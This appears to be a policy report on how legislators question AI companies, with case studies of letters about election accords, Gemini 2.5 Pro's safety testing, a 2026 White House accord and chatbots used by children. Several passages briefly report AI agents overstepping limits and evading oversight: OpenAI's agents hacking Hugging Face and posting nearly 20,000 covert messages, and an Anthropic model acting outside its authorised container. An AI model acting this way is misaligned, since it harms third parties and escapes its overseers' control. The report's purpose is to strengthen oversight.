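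Sanders ended by warning that if the companies did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will". The threat was probably lawful but not very credible. Axios, which received the letter first, judged in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) that AI legislation led by a progressive was unlikely to pass in that Congress. Giving the letter to a news outlet first suggests that Sanders was writing at least partly for voters and other politicians. The letter may have served that purpose well, even though it gave the companies little reason to change course.

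### Van Hollen's request for access

On 10 September 2026 Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called on Sam Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI could grant this request without publishing anything or halting its work. Van Hollen cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

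Sending the information to an agency avoids two problems with sending it to a senator. The agency has staff who can interpret technical evidence, and federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without authority. The agency can also confirm to the senator that it received the information, without revealing its contents.

But "access to information" can mean anything from a briefing to the model itself. OpenAI could also have argued that a process already existed, because the Trump administration had asked AI companies, in an executive order of 2 June, to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. As of early August, the administration had not said publicly what its testing framework contained, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

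OpenAI's public response did not address access. A spokesperson answered both Van Hollen and Josh Hawley, who had sent a separate inquiry, with a single statement that the company had investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report. A senator could make such a reply harder to give by naming one agency, listing the material it should receive (for example, the complete records of the agents' actions during the incident) and setting a date. The senator could also send the agency a copy of the letter and ask it to say on that date whether it had received the material.

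### One company or many

A letter to one company can include detailed questions that apply only to that company. When Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, he asked how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The disadvantage is that the company may feel singled out and complain that its rivals are no better.

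Writing to several companies lets a legislator compare them. In May 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked seven companies how they were dealing with political bias, misinformation and unreliable sources in their models before the midterms (Representative Lawler's office, *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections*, 2026). But the answers can only be compared if every company receives the same questions and has to answer in the same units. A legislator could send every company the same short set of core questions and add two or three that fit each recipient.

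### Who signs, and when

Signatories from both parties make it harder for a company to dismiss a letter as electioneering. This matters most for subjects on which the parties distrust each other, such as the political bias of chatbots. But both sides have to accept the wording, which can make the letter milder. After the Hugging Face incident, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Ogles (2026) wrote that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist" and that they looked forward to working with industry. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote alone that September and were much harsher. Joint letters can be sharp too, though, and the two senators have written some together.

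Hawley used his position as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management to open an investigation and ask OpenAI for documents by 1 October, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports. A legislator outside the committee who understands the subject better, or cares about it more, can still draft a letter and look for a committee member to co-sign it.

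The timing of a letter can affect how much a legislator's signature matters. The Democrats who wrote to AI companies in the summer of 2026 were in the minority, but their party won both chambers in November and gains the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A company that ignored one of them in August might be dealing with a committee chair in January. On election night Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

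### How long to give, and whether to publish

Legislators have recently given AI companies between about ten days and a month to reply to their letters. Hawley and Blumenthal gave Google 12 days to answer nine questions about AI in schools (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*). Blumenthal gave OpenAI 15 days, Hawley gave it about three weeks, and Lawler and Gottheimer gave 30 days to the seven companies they wrote to, as MeriTalk reports.

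A short deadline suits questions about facts the company already has or a decision it is about to make, such as releasing a model. It suits questions that require collecting data poorly, because it gives the company an excuse to reply with whatever is already on its website. A legislator who wants both kinds of information can ask for the basic facts within 10 days and the documents within 30.

Companies sometimes miss these deadlines. Warner wrote to OpenAI in 2024, and the company's answer, signed by Makanju (2024), was dated five days after the deadline. But a deadline still sets a day when the legislator can call the company late and reporters can ask about it.

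Most legislators publish their letters. A private letter may get a franker answer, especially about a security weakness that the company has not yet fixed, but the public cannot check whether the company complied. A legislator could instead ask for a public answer and a confidential annex, with a public list of what the annex contains. The legislator would have to say in advance who would see the annex, and show it to no one else. Five Democratic senators made a similar request in August 2026, when they asked the Trump administration about its limits on access to AI models and requested an unclassified response "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk.

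Another compromise is to request a briefing, as Ogles and Ramirez did in a letter they announced publicly (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Unlike a letter, a briefing usually leaves no text that others can check. A legislator can partly make up for this by sending the company a written summary of what its staff said and inviting corrections.

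### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose that a legislator's first draft asks OpenAI, "What are you doing to keep models safe?" The company can answer truthfully by sending a link to its safety page. Each addition below makes that harder:

| Addition | The question becomes | Evasion it closes |
|---|---|---|
| A named model and risk | "How did you test Astra for dangerous cyber capabilities?" | Describing general policies, or a model with a better record |
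| A date | "How did you test Astra for dangerous cyber capabilities before releasing it on 3 September 2026?" | Counting tests that began after the release, or that the company only plans |
| A quantity | "How many outside organisations tested Astra for dangerous cyber capabilities before you released it on 3 September 2026, and how many days did each have?" | Calling the testing "extensive" or "rigorous" |
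| A document | The same question, followed by "Please send each organisation's final report, and mark anything you have removed and why." | Writing a flattering summary of the results |

The last version of the request may still not get a useful answer. OpenAI might count an organisation that saw only an early version of Astra, so the legislator should ask which version each one tested. The company might also refuse to send the reports, saying they would help hackers. It should still be able to give their dates, authors and length, and the letter can ask for these in advance.

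Legislators have already asked questions of this kind. In a letter written by Representative Kevin Mullin, House members asked Meta how its staffing and budget for election integrity in 2026 differed from those in 2020 and 2024, according to Mullin's office. To answer properly, Meta would have to give figures for all three years. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment meant to confine it. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, as Casar's office complained in September. Precise questions make such omissions easy to point out, even though they cannot force a company to answer.

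A question can also be too narrow. The July attack on Hugging Face involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Representative Casar's office. A legislator who had asked only about named models could have received an accurate answer that left out the more dangerous system. It is safer to add "and any unreleased model that you have used or tested since 1 January" after the model's name.

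## Checking whether companies kept their voluntary promises

A legislator who asks about an existing promise only has to find out whether the company kept it. That can be hard if the promise was vague or the letter does not ask for the facts needed to tell.

### The Munich accord on elections

The technology companies that made promises about the 2024 elections at the Munich Security Conference did so in the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included makers of AI models and social media platforms, but also the chip designer Arm and the security firm McAfee. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an assessment by a law and policy institute at New York University, 27 companies signed and made eight commitments:

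1. Develop technology, such as watermarks, that helps to tell AI-generated election content from authentic material.
2. Assess their own AI models for election risks.
3. Detect deceptive AI content on their platforms.
4. Respond to it, for example by labelling it or enforcing their rules.
5. Share tools and good practice with other companies.
6. Tell the public about their policies and actions.
7. Work with civil society groups and outside experts.
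8. Educate the public about AI-generated election content.

The companies agreed on no common measures of progress, and the accord gave outside groups no way to audit their claims.

On 14 May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask the companies what they had done so far. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) lists 26 recipients. Warner sent them all the same nine questions and gave them ten days to answer. He asked whether they attached content credentials to media made with their products, and whether their licences required other companies that built on those products to do the same. He asked what they had done to educate voters, journalists, candidates and election officials, and whether they had developed tools to detect AI-generated content. In separate questions, he asked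 platforms and makers of generative AI how victims of impersonation could report it. He also asked the platforms whether they would join a common database of content that broke their rules.

These questions did not quite match the promises. Warner did not ask whether the companies had assessed their models for election risks, although they had promised to do so.

On 7 August, Senator Mark Warner published the replies with his assessment of them (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down*, 2024). He thanked the companies for engaging and saw room for cooperation on standards, but he found them vague about how they enforced their own rules and how much they spent on enforcement. He also found that they had done little with local media and election officials and had no robust way of sharing information about harmful content with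 one another. He was disappointed that few had given users clear channels for reporting impersonation and having it addressed, and he mentioned older people who are defrauded and teenagers who are extorted with fake sexual images.

Warner's complaint about reporting channels is difficult to check. In the replies, the Brennan Center found some way of reporting harmful content or rule-breaking at 13 of the 20 companies that answered. X described a special channel for impersonation and Microsoft had a portal for candidates and campaigns, but many of the others had only general complaint forms. OpenAI mentioned a way to report chatbots in its store that broke its rules, which would do little for someone whose face or voice a stranger had faked. Warner may well have been right that few of these channels were clear or led to a remedy. But he did not say which companies had satisfied him, so the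 others had no example to copy and nobody could later count how many had improved.

In CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*, Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, said he had searched the replies for any number showing how much these efforts affected the threat and found none. TikTok wrote that more than 37 million creators had flagged realistic AI-generated content, and X wrote that users had seen its crowd-sourced fact-checking notes nine billion times in 2024. But these figures measure activity, not how many voters saw a deceptive fake or how many fakes the companies missed. Warner had asked for only one figure, the "engagement rate" of the companies' public education work, which also measures activity.

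### How many companies answered

Accounts of the Munich letters give different totals, but the totals can be reconciled. Of the 27 signatories, only Zefr is missing from Warner's list of 26 recipients. Twenty of the 26 replied, and Warner named four that did not: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. The remaining two, GitHub and LinkedIn, belong to Microsoft, and the Brennan Center scored them from Microsoft's reply. Counting them as having replied gives 22 of 26, which matches the Brennan Center's figure of 85 percent.

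CyberScoop linked to only 19 replies. The missing one came from ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The file name of that reply is dated 8 August, a day after Warner's announcement and 11 weeks after his deadline. ElevenLabs may have replied because it did not want to appear among the companies that had stayed silent, in which case publishing the list got Warner one more reply.

### What the Brennan Center measured

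The Brennan Center compared the replies to Warner with progress updates that signatories could publish on the accord's website in September 2024 and with answers to its own request that December. For each company, it rated each commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress", and kept the best rating from any of the three sources. It excluded commitments that did not fit a company's business, so it did not expect Arm to have a policy on deceptive content.

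The Brennan Center reported that 85 percent of companies gave Warner some information, while fewer than half used either of the other two routes. Replies to Warner addressed 75 percent of the commitments on average, compared with 66.4 percent across all three routes.

The Brennan Center said that it accepted the companies' claims without verifying them. It counted a commitment as met if the company described relevant actions in enough detail. Google and OpenAI received full marks on all eight commitments. The Brennan Center praised Google's reply to Warner for specifics such as a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, and criticised X for writing that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without explaining what they did. A company with a large policy staff can describe modest efforts at length, so the scores are good evidence of how fully each company reported but much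 weaker evidence of how it behaved.

Some companies also lost marks for not answering a question that Warner had never asked. The commitment to assess models for election risks applied to 15 of the 20 companies that replied to him, and the Brennan Center marked eight of those replies as not meeting it, including Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's. When the Brennan Center wrote to OpenAI in December, the company described how outside experts tested its models, and its rating rose to "met". Meta gained partial credit for mentioning such tests in its September update. Microsoft never mentioned any, and its rating does not show whether it did none or nobody pressed it about them.

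Warner's letter still drew more answers than the Brennan Center's request, to which 12 of the 27 signatories responded. His office and committee probably helped, but so did the timing, because he wrote six months before the American election and the Brennan Center wrote a month after it. Of the companies that ignored Warner, Gen and Inflection answered the Brennan Center, and Nota posted an update on the accord's website. Only NetApp and Zefr reported nothing by any route.

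### The British letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind on 29 August 2025 could cite a more exact promise. Volunteers for PauseAI UK, the campaign group behind the letter, had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. Fortune counted 60 signatories that day, and the version that PauseAI UK published lists 63. Only 14 of the 63 were MPs, while 22 sat in the House of Lords and 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The letter set no deadline.

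The signatories accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google had signed in Seoul the year before. They quoted its promises to test models "before deploying" them, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate, to be publicly transparent about its testing, and to disclose "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It did not initially publish a model card describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. A six-page card followed three weeks later according to Fortune, or a month later according to the signatories. In May Google said a more detailed technical report would accompany the final version, and it appeared to publish one in late June. The signatories wrote two months later but did not mention the longer report, and this omission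 made Google's record look worse than it was.

Google denied breaking any commitment. It might argue that it had not yet deployed the model when it opened it to the public, because it had labelled the model "experimental". The signatories rejected this argument in advance, saying that a company deploys a model when it lets anyone on the internet use it. They were surely right, because the label did not make the model less able to cause harm. Google's model card was late by its critics' standards, but none of the passages the signatories quoted sets a date for publishing test results, so it is less clear that the card was late under the promise itself.

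The complaint about outside testers was stronger. Google could have kept that part of its promise with one sentence naming the testers or saying there were none. According to the signatories, it instead refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. On the day of the letter, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the institute had. The letter may have prompted this answer, or Google may have decided to tell a reporter who asked again.

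The signatories made three requests, and Google's statement to Fortune went only a small way towards meeting them:

| Request | Google's statement on 29 August 2025 | How to check a later Gemini release |
|---|---|---|
| Define "deployment" to include any model the public can use | Unmet: no definition | Look for a published definition, and see whether Google applies it to previews and experimental versions |
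| Publish a timeline for safety reports on all future models | Unmet: no timeline | Compare the date of the report with the first day the public could use the model |
| For each model, name the government agencies and outside testers, with exact dates | Partly met: named the AI Security Institute for Gemini 2.5, but no other tester and no dates | Look for each tester's name, the version it tested and when |

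If Google published a model card on the day it released a later model, it would give the public most of what the second request was meant to provide. This would not strictly meet the request, because the signatories wanted Google to commit to a schedule in advance. The third request should be graded separately for each release, and a phrase such as "third-party testers" should get only partial credit. Because the institute is part of the government, an MP can also ask a minister which Gemini versions it tested and when, which would avoid relying on Google for the answer.

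### Precise promises and common questions

The British signatories could make most of their case from public evidence, since anyone could check the model's release date and whether its six-page model card named outside testers. Warner was dealing with promises that were harder to check. A company can cite a single meeting as evidence that it worked with civil society, or cite its membership of an industry group as evidence that it shared good practice, as several did.

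However, a precise promise gives a company a reason to argue about definitions. Google relied on the word "experimental". OpenAI, another Seoul signatory, declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. A promised quantity, such as the computing power that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023, also needs a stated starting point and period. A legislator who finds such a gap can ask the company to settle the definition before its next release, as the British letter did.

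Warner sent every company the same questions, so it was obvious who had not answered, and the Brennan Center could score the replies. The British letter went only to Google, so it could not show whether Google was worse than its rivals. Fortune noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. If the parliamentarians had asked every Seoul signatory for its latest model's release date, model card date and outside testers, they could have published a table of the answers. Google would have found it harder to complain of unfair treatment, and a company with a good record would have had a reason to reply quickly.

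Asking every company the same questions also causes problems. Trend Micro, a security firm, had to explain that it had created no resources for independent media because of its line of business. Because the companies answered in free prose, the Brennan Center had to decide what counted as an answer. OpenAI gave a general account of its election work instead of answering Warner's questions one by one. A legislator can avoid much of this by listing the promises and asking, for each one, what the company did, when it did it, and where an outsider can see the evidence. Companies could mark a promise as irrelevant to them if they gave a reason.

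Asking for evidence matters because some claims are much harder to test than others, even within one letter. Makanju wrote that ChatGPT would send Americans who asked where to vote to CanIVote.org. A legislator's intern could have tested this in a minute. She also wrote that OpenAI's tool for recognising DALL·E 3 images had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests, but she gave no figure, and the company had only just opened applications for outside testers. The Brennan Center tested neither kind of claim, and Warner did not report testing any. Both efforts would have been more useful if they had checked even one claim per company, because a company that expects a spot check has a reason to be careful about everything it writes.

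### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page set of promises about the most capable AI models, which the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

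ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** These are to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
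- **An internal team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** The auditor is to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
- **An independent committee of the board.** The committee is to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company acts on them.

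The companies also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord also doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they should apply, and that Warner called Trump unserious about the risks of AI.

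Supporters see some of these gaps as strengths. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing. It also reports the argument that public promises could let the Federal Trade Commission punish a company that breaks them. The commission would not need to prove intent to deceive, but it could struggle to show that a promise as vague as "robust internal controls" was likely to mislead consumers. A letter could help by asking for statements of fact. If a company falsely wrote "we hired this auditor on 20 December", an agency would have a much simpler case.

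In September the companies set no dates. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and accepted five deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from the White House's statement. The deadlines make the accord much easier to check by letter, though only up to a point:

| Promise and deadline | What a letter could establish | What it would leave open |
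|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety, 31 December 2026 | The team's size, its head and whom it reports to | Whether managers listen to it |
| Hire an external auditor, 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, the contract date, its other business with the company, and which models and records it may examine | Whether the audit is thorough |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announced one, and with what dates | Whether the planned controls would work |
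| Have minimum internal standards for those controls, 31 January 2027 | The text, if the company will share it | Whether the minimum is high enough |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee, 31 January 2027 | The date, who attended, and the members' ties to the company | Whether the committee changed anything |

The promise about the board committee is weaker than it looks. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company could miss that date and still truthfully reply that it had aimed for it.

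The companies promised controls to ensure that their models would not hack other systems. Even one incident would be evidence that those controls had failed, so a legislator can ask about incidents rather than whether the controls are "robust", which is impossible to judge from a letter. A legislator could ask each company how many times since 29 September one of its models, released or not, had entered a system without permission, and when the company told the system's owner. The answers would depend on the companies' honesty and on how well they monitor their models. A company that reported no incidents might have missed them, so the legislator should also ask how it looked.

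Three of the deadlines fall on 31 December, three days before Democrats take over the committees. A new chair could write about those promises in the first week of January and about the others in February. A legislator could also ask Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, whether they would accept the same terms, as Warner did in 2023 with companies that had not joined the first White House commitments.

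The auditors will know more than any legislator about whether the controls work, but companies often bind auditors to confidentiality. A letter could therefore ask each company to let its auditor tell Congress whether the company withheld anything the auditor asked to see. Stan reports that the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. A legislator could ask when the auditor will deliver its first report and whether the company will publish the conclusions. Giving a date would make the promise the company signed in September more precise.

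## Asking for changes to chatbots used by children

Outsiders can rarely check a company's internal safety controls, but anyone with a test account can see what a chatbot will discuss with a 14-year-old. In 2025 US senators wrote several letters about chatbots used by children, and within months Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI had each restricted how teenagers could use their chatbots. But parents were suing some of the companies over the harms the senators had raised, and regulators were investigating, so the letters may have contributed little to these changes.

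### The letter to Character.AI, Chai and Replika

On 2 April 2025 Alex Padilla and Peter Welch, Democratic senators from California and Vermont, wrote to three makers of companion chatbots, which play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. The companies were Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Chai Research and Luka (which makes Replika). Several families had already sued Character.AI, including the family of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide (CNN, 2025).

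The copy sent to Chai, published by the Office of Senator Alex Padilla (2025), contains four sets of questions. The senators asked what safety measures the company had introduced, when, and with what evidence that they worked. They also asked how its training data affected the risk of unsuitable content, who made decisions about safety and how many staff worked on it, and how the company looked after workers who dealt with disturbing material. They requested "prompt responses" but set no deadline, and they did not ask for any change to the product. *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025) described the letters in more demanding terms, saying that the senators were pushing the companies to ensure that their products did not contribute to suicide or self-harm.

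The question about safety measures and their dates was good because a full answer would have given the senators a baseline for judging later changes. Character.AI told CNN that it took their concerns "very seriously" and was in contact with both offices, while Luka and Chai did not respond to CNN, according to Futurism. None of the three appears to have published its answers.

Padilla had been working on the subject before his April letter. After a Judiciary Committee hearing in February, he sent a written question about companion chatbots to one of the witnesses, the lawyer Carrie Goldberg. *Questions for the Record from Senator Alex Padilla* (Goldberg, 2025) includes almost the same sentence about two suicides that he used in April. In June he and three other Democrats urged Meta to investigate and limit chatbots that falsely claimed to be licensed therapists, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys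 General To AI Chatbot Companies* (2025). By October he was writing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead. In *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson* (Schiff and Padilla, 2025), he and his fellow Californian asked for a briefing by 31 October on how the commission's review of chatbots would deal with the risks to children. This was a sensible next step because the commission can order companies to answer.

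### The letters to Meta

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Singh (2025), in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*, the company had already removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A reporter's questions had therefore led Meta to change the worst of its rules before any senator wrote about them.

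Josh Hawley wrote the next day as chair of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, and announced an investigation. In Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, he gave Meta five weeks, until 19 September, to produce:

- every draft and version of the rules
- a list of the products they covered, and documents on how Meta enforced them
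- safety reviews and incident reports that mentioned minors
- what Meta had told the public, the FTC and Congress about protecting minors
- records showing who had changed the rules, when and why

He also told Meta to preserve all relevant material, including work messages on employees' personal devices. He did not ask Meta to change its chatbots. His letter is suited to investigating who was to blame. Because he wrote on behalf of a subcommittee, Meta's lawyers would have had to consider the law against obstructing a congressional inquiry before deleting anything.

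On 19 August ten senators, eight Democrats and the Republicans Hawley and Katie Britt, sent Meta 11 questions to answer by 1 September. They asked Meta to commit to keeping chatbots from attempting romantic relationships with children, making it more visible that AI characters are not real people, ending advertising targeted at under-18s, and spending more on research into how chatbots affect children's development (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2025). They also requested Meta's updated policies and its procedures for referring children at risk of self-harm to help. Some of the questions were easy to evade. The senators asked for the maximum time that Meta felt under-18s should spend with its chatbots, which Meta could answer with an opinion, and Meta could have satisfied the request for more research by hiring one researcher.

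On 8 September, Ed Markey (2025) asked Meta to stop giving minors access to its chatbots until it could show that they would not endanger children's privacy and safety. He asked for an answer by 29 September. He had made the same request in 2023, and Meta replied within a month. According to Markey, Meta ignored his question about research on young users but confirmed that it trained its AI on teenagers' conversations. He used that admission against the company two years later, so even an incomplete reply can be useful to a legislator.

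Meta does not appear to have published a reply to any of these three letters. AFP's *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025) reports that, after Hawley's letter, a spokesperson told the agency that the company had clear policies prohibiting content that sexualises children. The statement did not explain how the internal rules had come to permit romance.

### What happened, in order

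| Date | Pressure on the companies | Change to a product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her son | |
| 2 April 2025 | Padilla and Welch write to three companion chatbot makers | |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes Meta's chatbot rules | Meta has already removed the passages on romance with children |
| 15 August 2025 | Hawley writes to Meta and opens an investigation | |
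| 19 August 2025 | Ten senators write to Meta | |
| 25 August 2025 | Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions write to Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and others | |
| Late August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI | |
| 28 August 2025 | Common Sense Media publishes critical tests of Meta AI | |
| 29 August 2025 | | Meta limits the topics and characters open to teenagers |
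| September 2025 | Markey writes to Meta; the FTC demands information from seven companies; bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces parental controls and launches them later in the month |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act on the 28th | Meta announces parental controls on the 17th; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
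| January 2026 | Garcia agrees to settle; Meta prepares for a trial in New Mexico | Meta announces on the 23rd that it will pause teenagers' access to AI characters |
| April 2026 | A Senate committee approves the GUARD Act on the 30th | Meta lets supervising parents see the topics their teenagers raise with its AI |
| July 2026 | | Meta begins alerting supervising parents to signs of suicide risk |
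| 26 August 2026 | Meta announces an agreement with 51 attorneys general | |
| 5 October 2026 | | Meta extends parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app |

### Which changes fit the letters

The limits Meta announced on 29 August 2025 are the most likely example of a change that a letter helped bring about. The company said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta also ruled out conversations about eating disorders and cut off teenagers' access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", leaving them with ones focused on education and creativity. The group of senators had asked for a commitment on romance ten days earlier, and Meta made its announcement three days before their deadline.

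But the senators were not the only ones pressing Meta that week. The attorneys general had demanded better protection of children four days before the announcement, according to PPC Land, and unlike the senators, each could take a company to court. The day before the announcement, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that advises families on technology, published tests showing that Meta AI readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Neither Hawley nor the ten senators had mentioned eating disorders, so that part of the change fits the tests better than the letters, though Meta would probably have needed more than a day's notice to act on the findings. The Reuters report that prompted the senators' letters also caused a public outcry, and Meta might well have introduced the limits on romance because of the outcry alone.

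Meta's later announcements met the ten senators' other requests unevenly:

| Request of 19 August 2025 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| No attempts at romance with children | Said ten days later that it was training its chatbots to avoid this with teenagers |
| More visible notice that AI characters are not people | Announced no such change for teenagers, then withdrew the characters from them in January 2026 |
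| A maximum time for under-18s | Gave no recommended figure in public, though parents can limit total app use to as little as 15 minutes a day |
| Procedures for children at risk of self-harm | Directed teenagers to expert help from August 2025 and began alerting parents in July 2026 |
| No targeted advertising to under-18s | Made no such commitment in its October 2025 or July 2026 announcements on teenagers and AI |

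The alerts to parents came 11 months after the senators' letter, so the letter is a weak explanation for them. By then, lawsuits had made the lack of such alerts a central complaint against the whole industry. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a system that flags worrying chats for a person to review before the company contacts the parent.

The Raines' lawsuit explains OpenAI's parental controls much better than the senators' letters described above, none of which went to OpenAI. According to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026), the Raines allege that ChatGPT flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI replies that it directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI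 announced its changes a week after the family sued. The changes included a way to notify parents when ChatGPT detected that a teenager was in acute distress, which addressed the family's complaint almost exactly. OpenAI had also received the attorneys general's letter, but the changes match the lawsuit more closely.

Character.AI made the most drastic change of the three companies when it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s. More than six months earlier, Padilla and Welch had asked the company only for information. It had since come under much heavier pressure. Garcia's lawsuit was still going, and other families, including that of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, had also sued. In September the FTC had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. The Western Journal opinion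 piece *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* quotes from the commission's demands.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, also affected Character.AI directly. Its sponsor was state senator Steve Padilla (not the US senator Padilla who had written in April). On 27 August he wrote to colleagues about Adam Raine's death (California State Senate, 2025). The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties resemble what the ten senators had asked of Meta, but they would have let Character.AI keep its teenage users.

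Character.AI's decision most closely matches the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the same month. The decision looks partly like pre-emptive self-regulation, since such a ban would harm a company less if it had already given up its teenage users. The decision also reduced the risk of further lawsuits. The company may have learned from the April letter that Congress was paying attention, but it is hard to credit the letter with more than that.

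On 17 October 2025, Meta announced parental controls that no senator's letter had asked for. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), written by two Meta executives, promised that parents could block individual AI characters or turn them all off, and see what topics their children discussed with Meta's AI. OpenAI had launched parental controls weeks earlier, so Meta may have been catching up with it as well as responding to the FTC.

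In January 2026, Meta came closer to doing what a senator had asked. Markey had asked it to keep minors away from all of its chatbots, and it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, including for users it suspected of lying about their age. It left its general AI assistant available to them. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters, to which the promised parental controls would apply. It was also less than two weeks from a trial in New Mexico, where the state's attorney general had sued it over children's safety. Its lawyers were trying to keep evidence about its chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The trial explains the timing better than Markey's deadline, which had passed almost four months before, though Markey could fairly say that he had asked for something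 similar since 2023.

### Whether the changes lasted

Meta called its August 2025 limits "interim", but it later replaced the limits on characters with the stricter pause. By July 2026 it had announced no date for giving teenagers a new version. Mosseri and Wang had promised parental controls for "early next year", but Meta did not introduce the tool showing topics until April. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that the company extended the same supervision to the separate app in October. There, parents can see the topics of the past seven days but not the conversations. By then Meta had also reached an agreement with attorneys general (Meta, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026), so it had reasons unconnected with Congress to keep adding protections.

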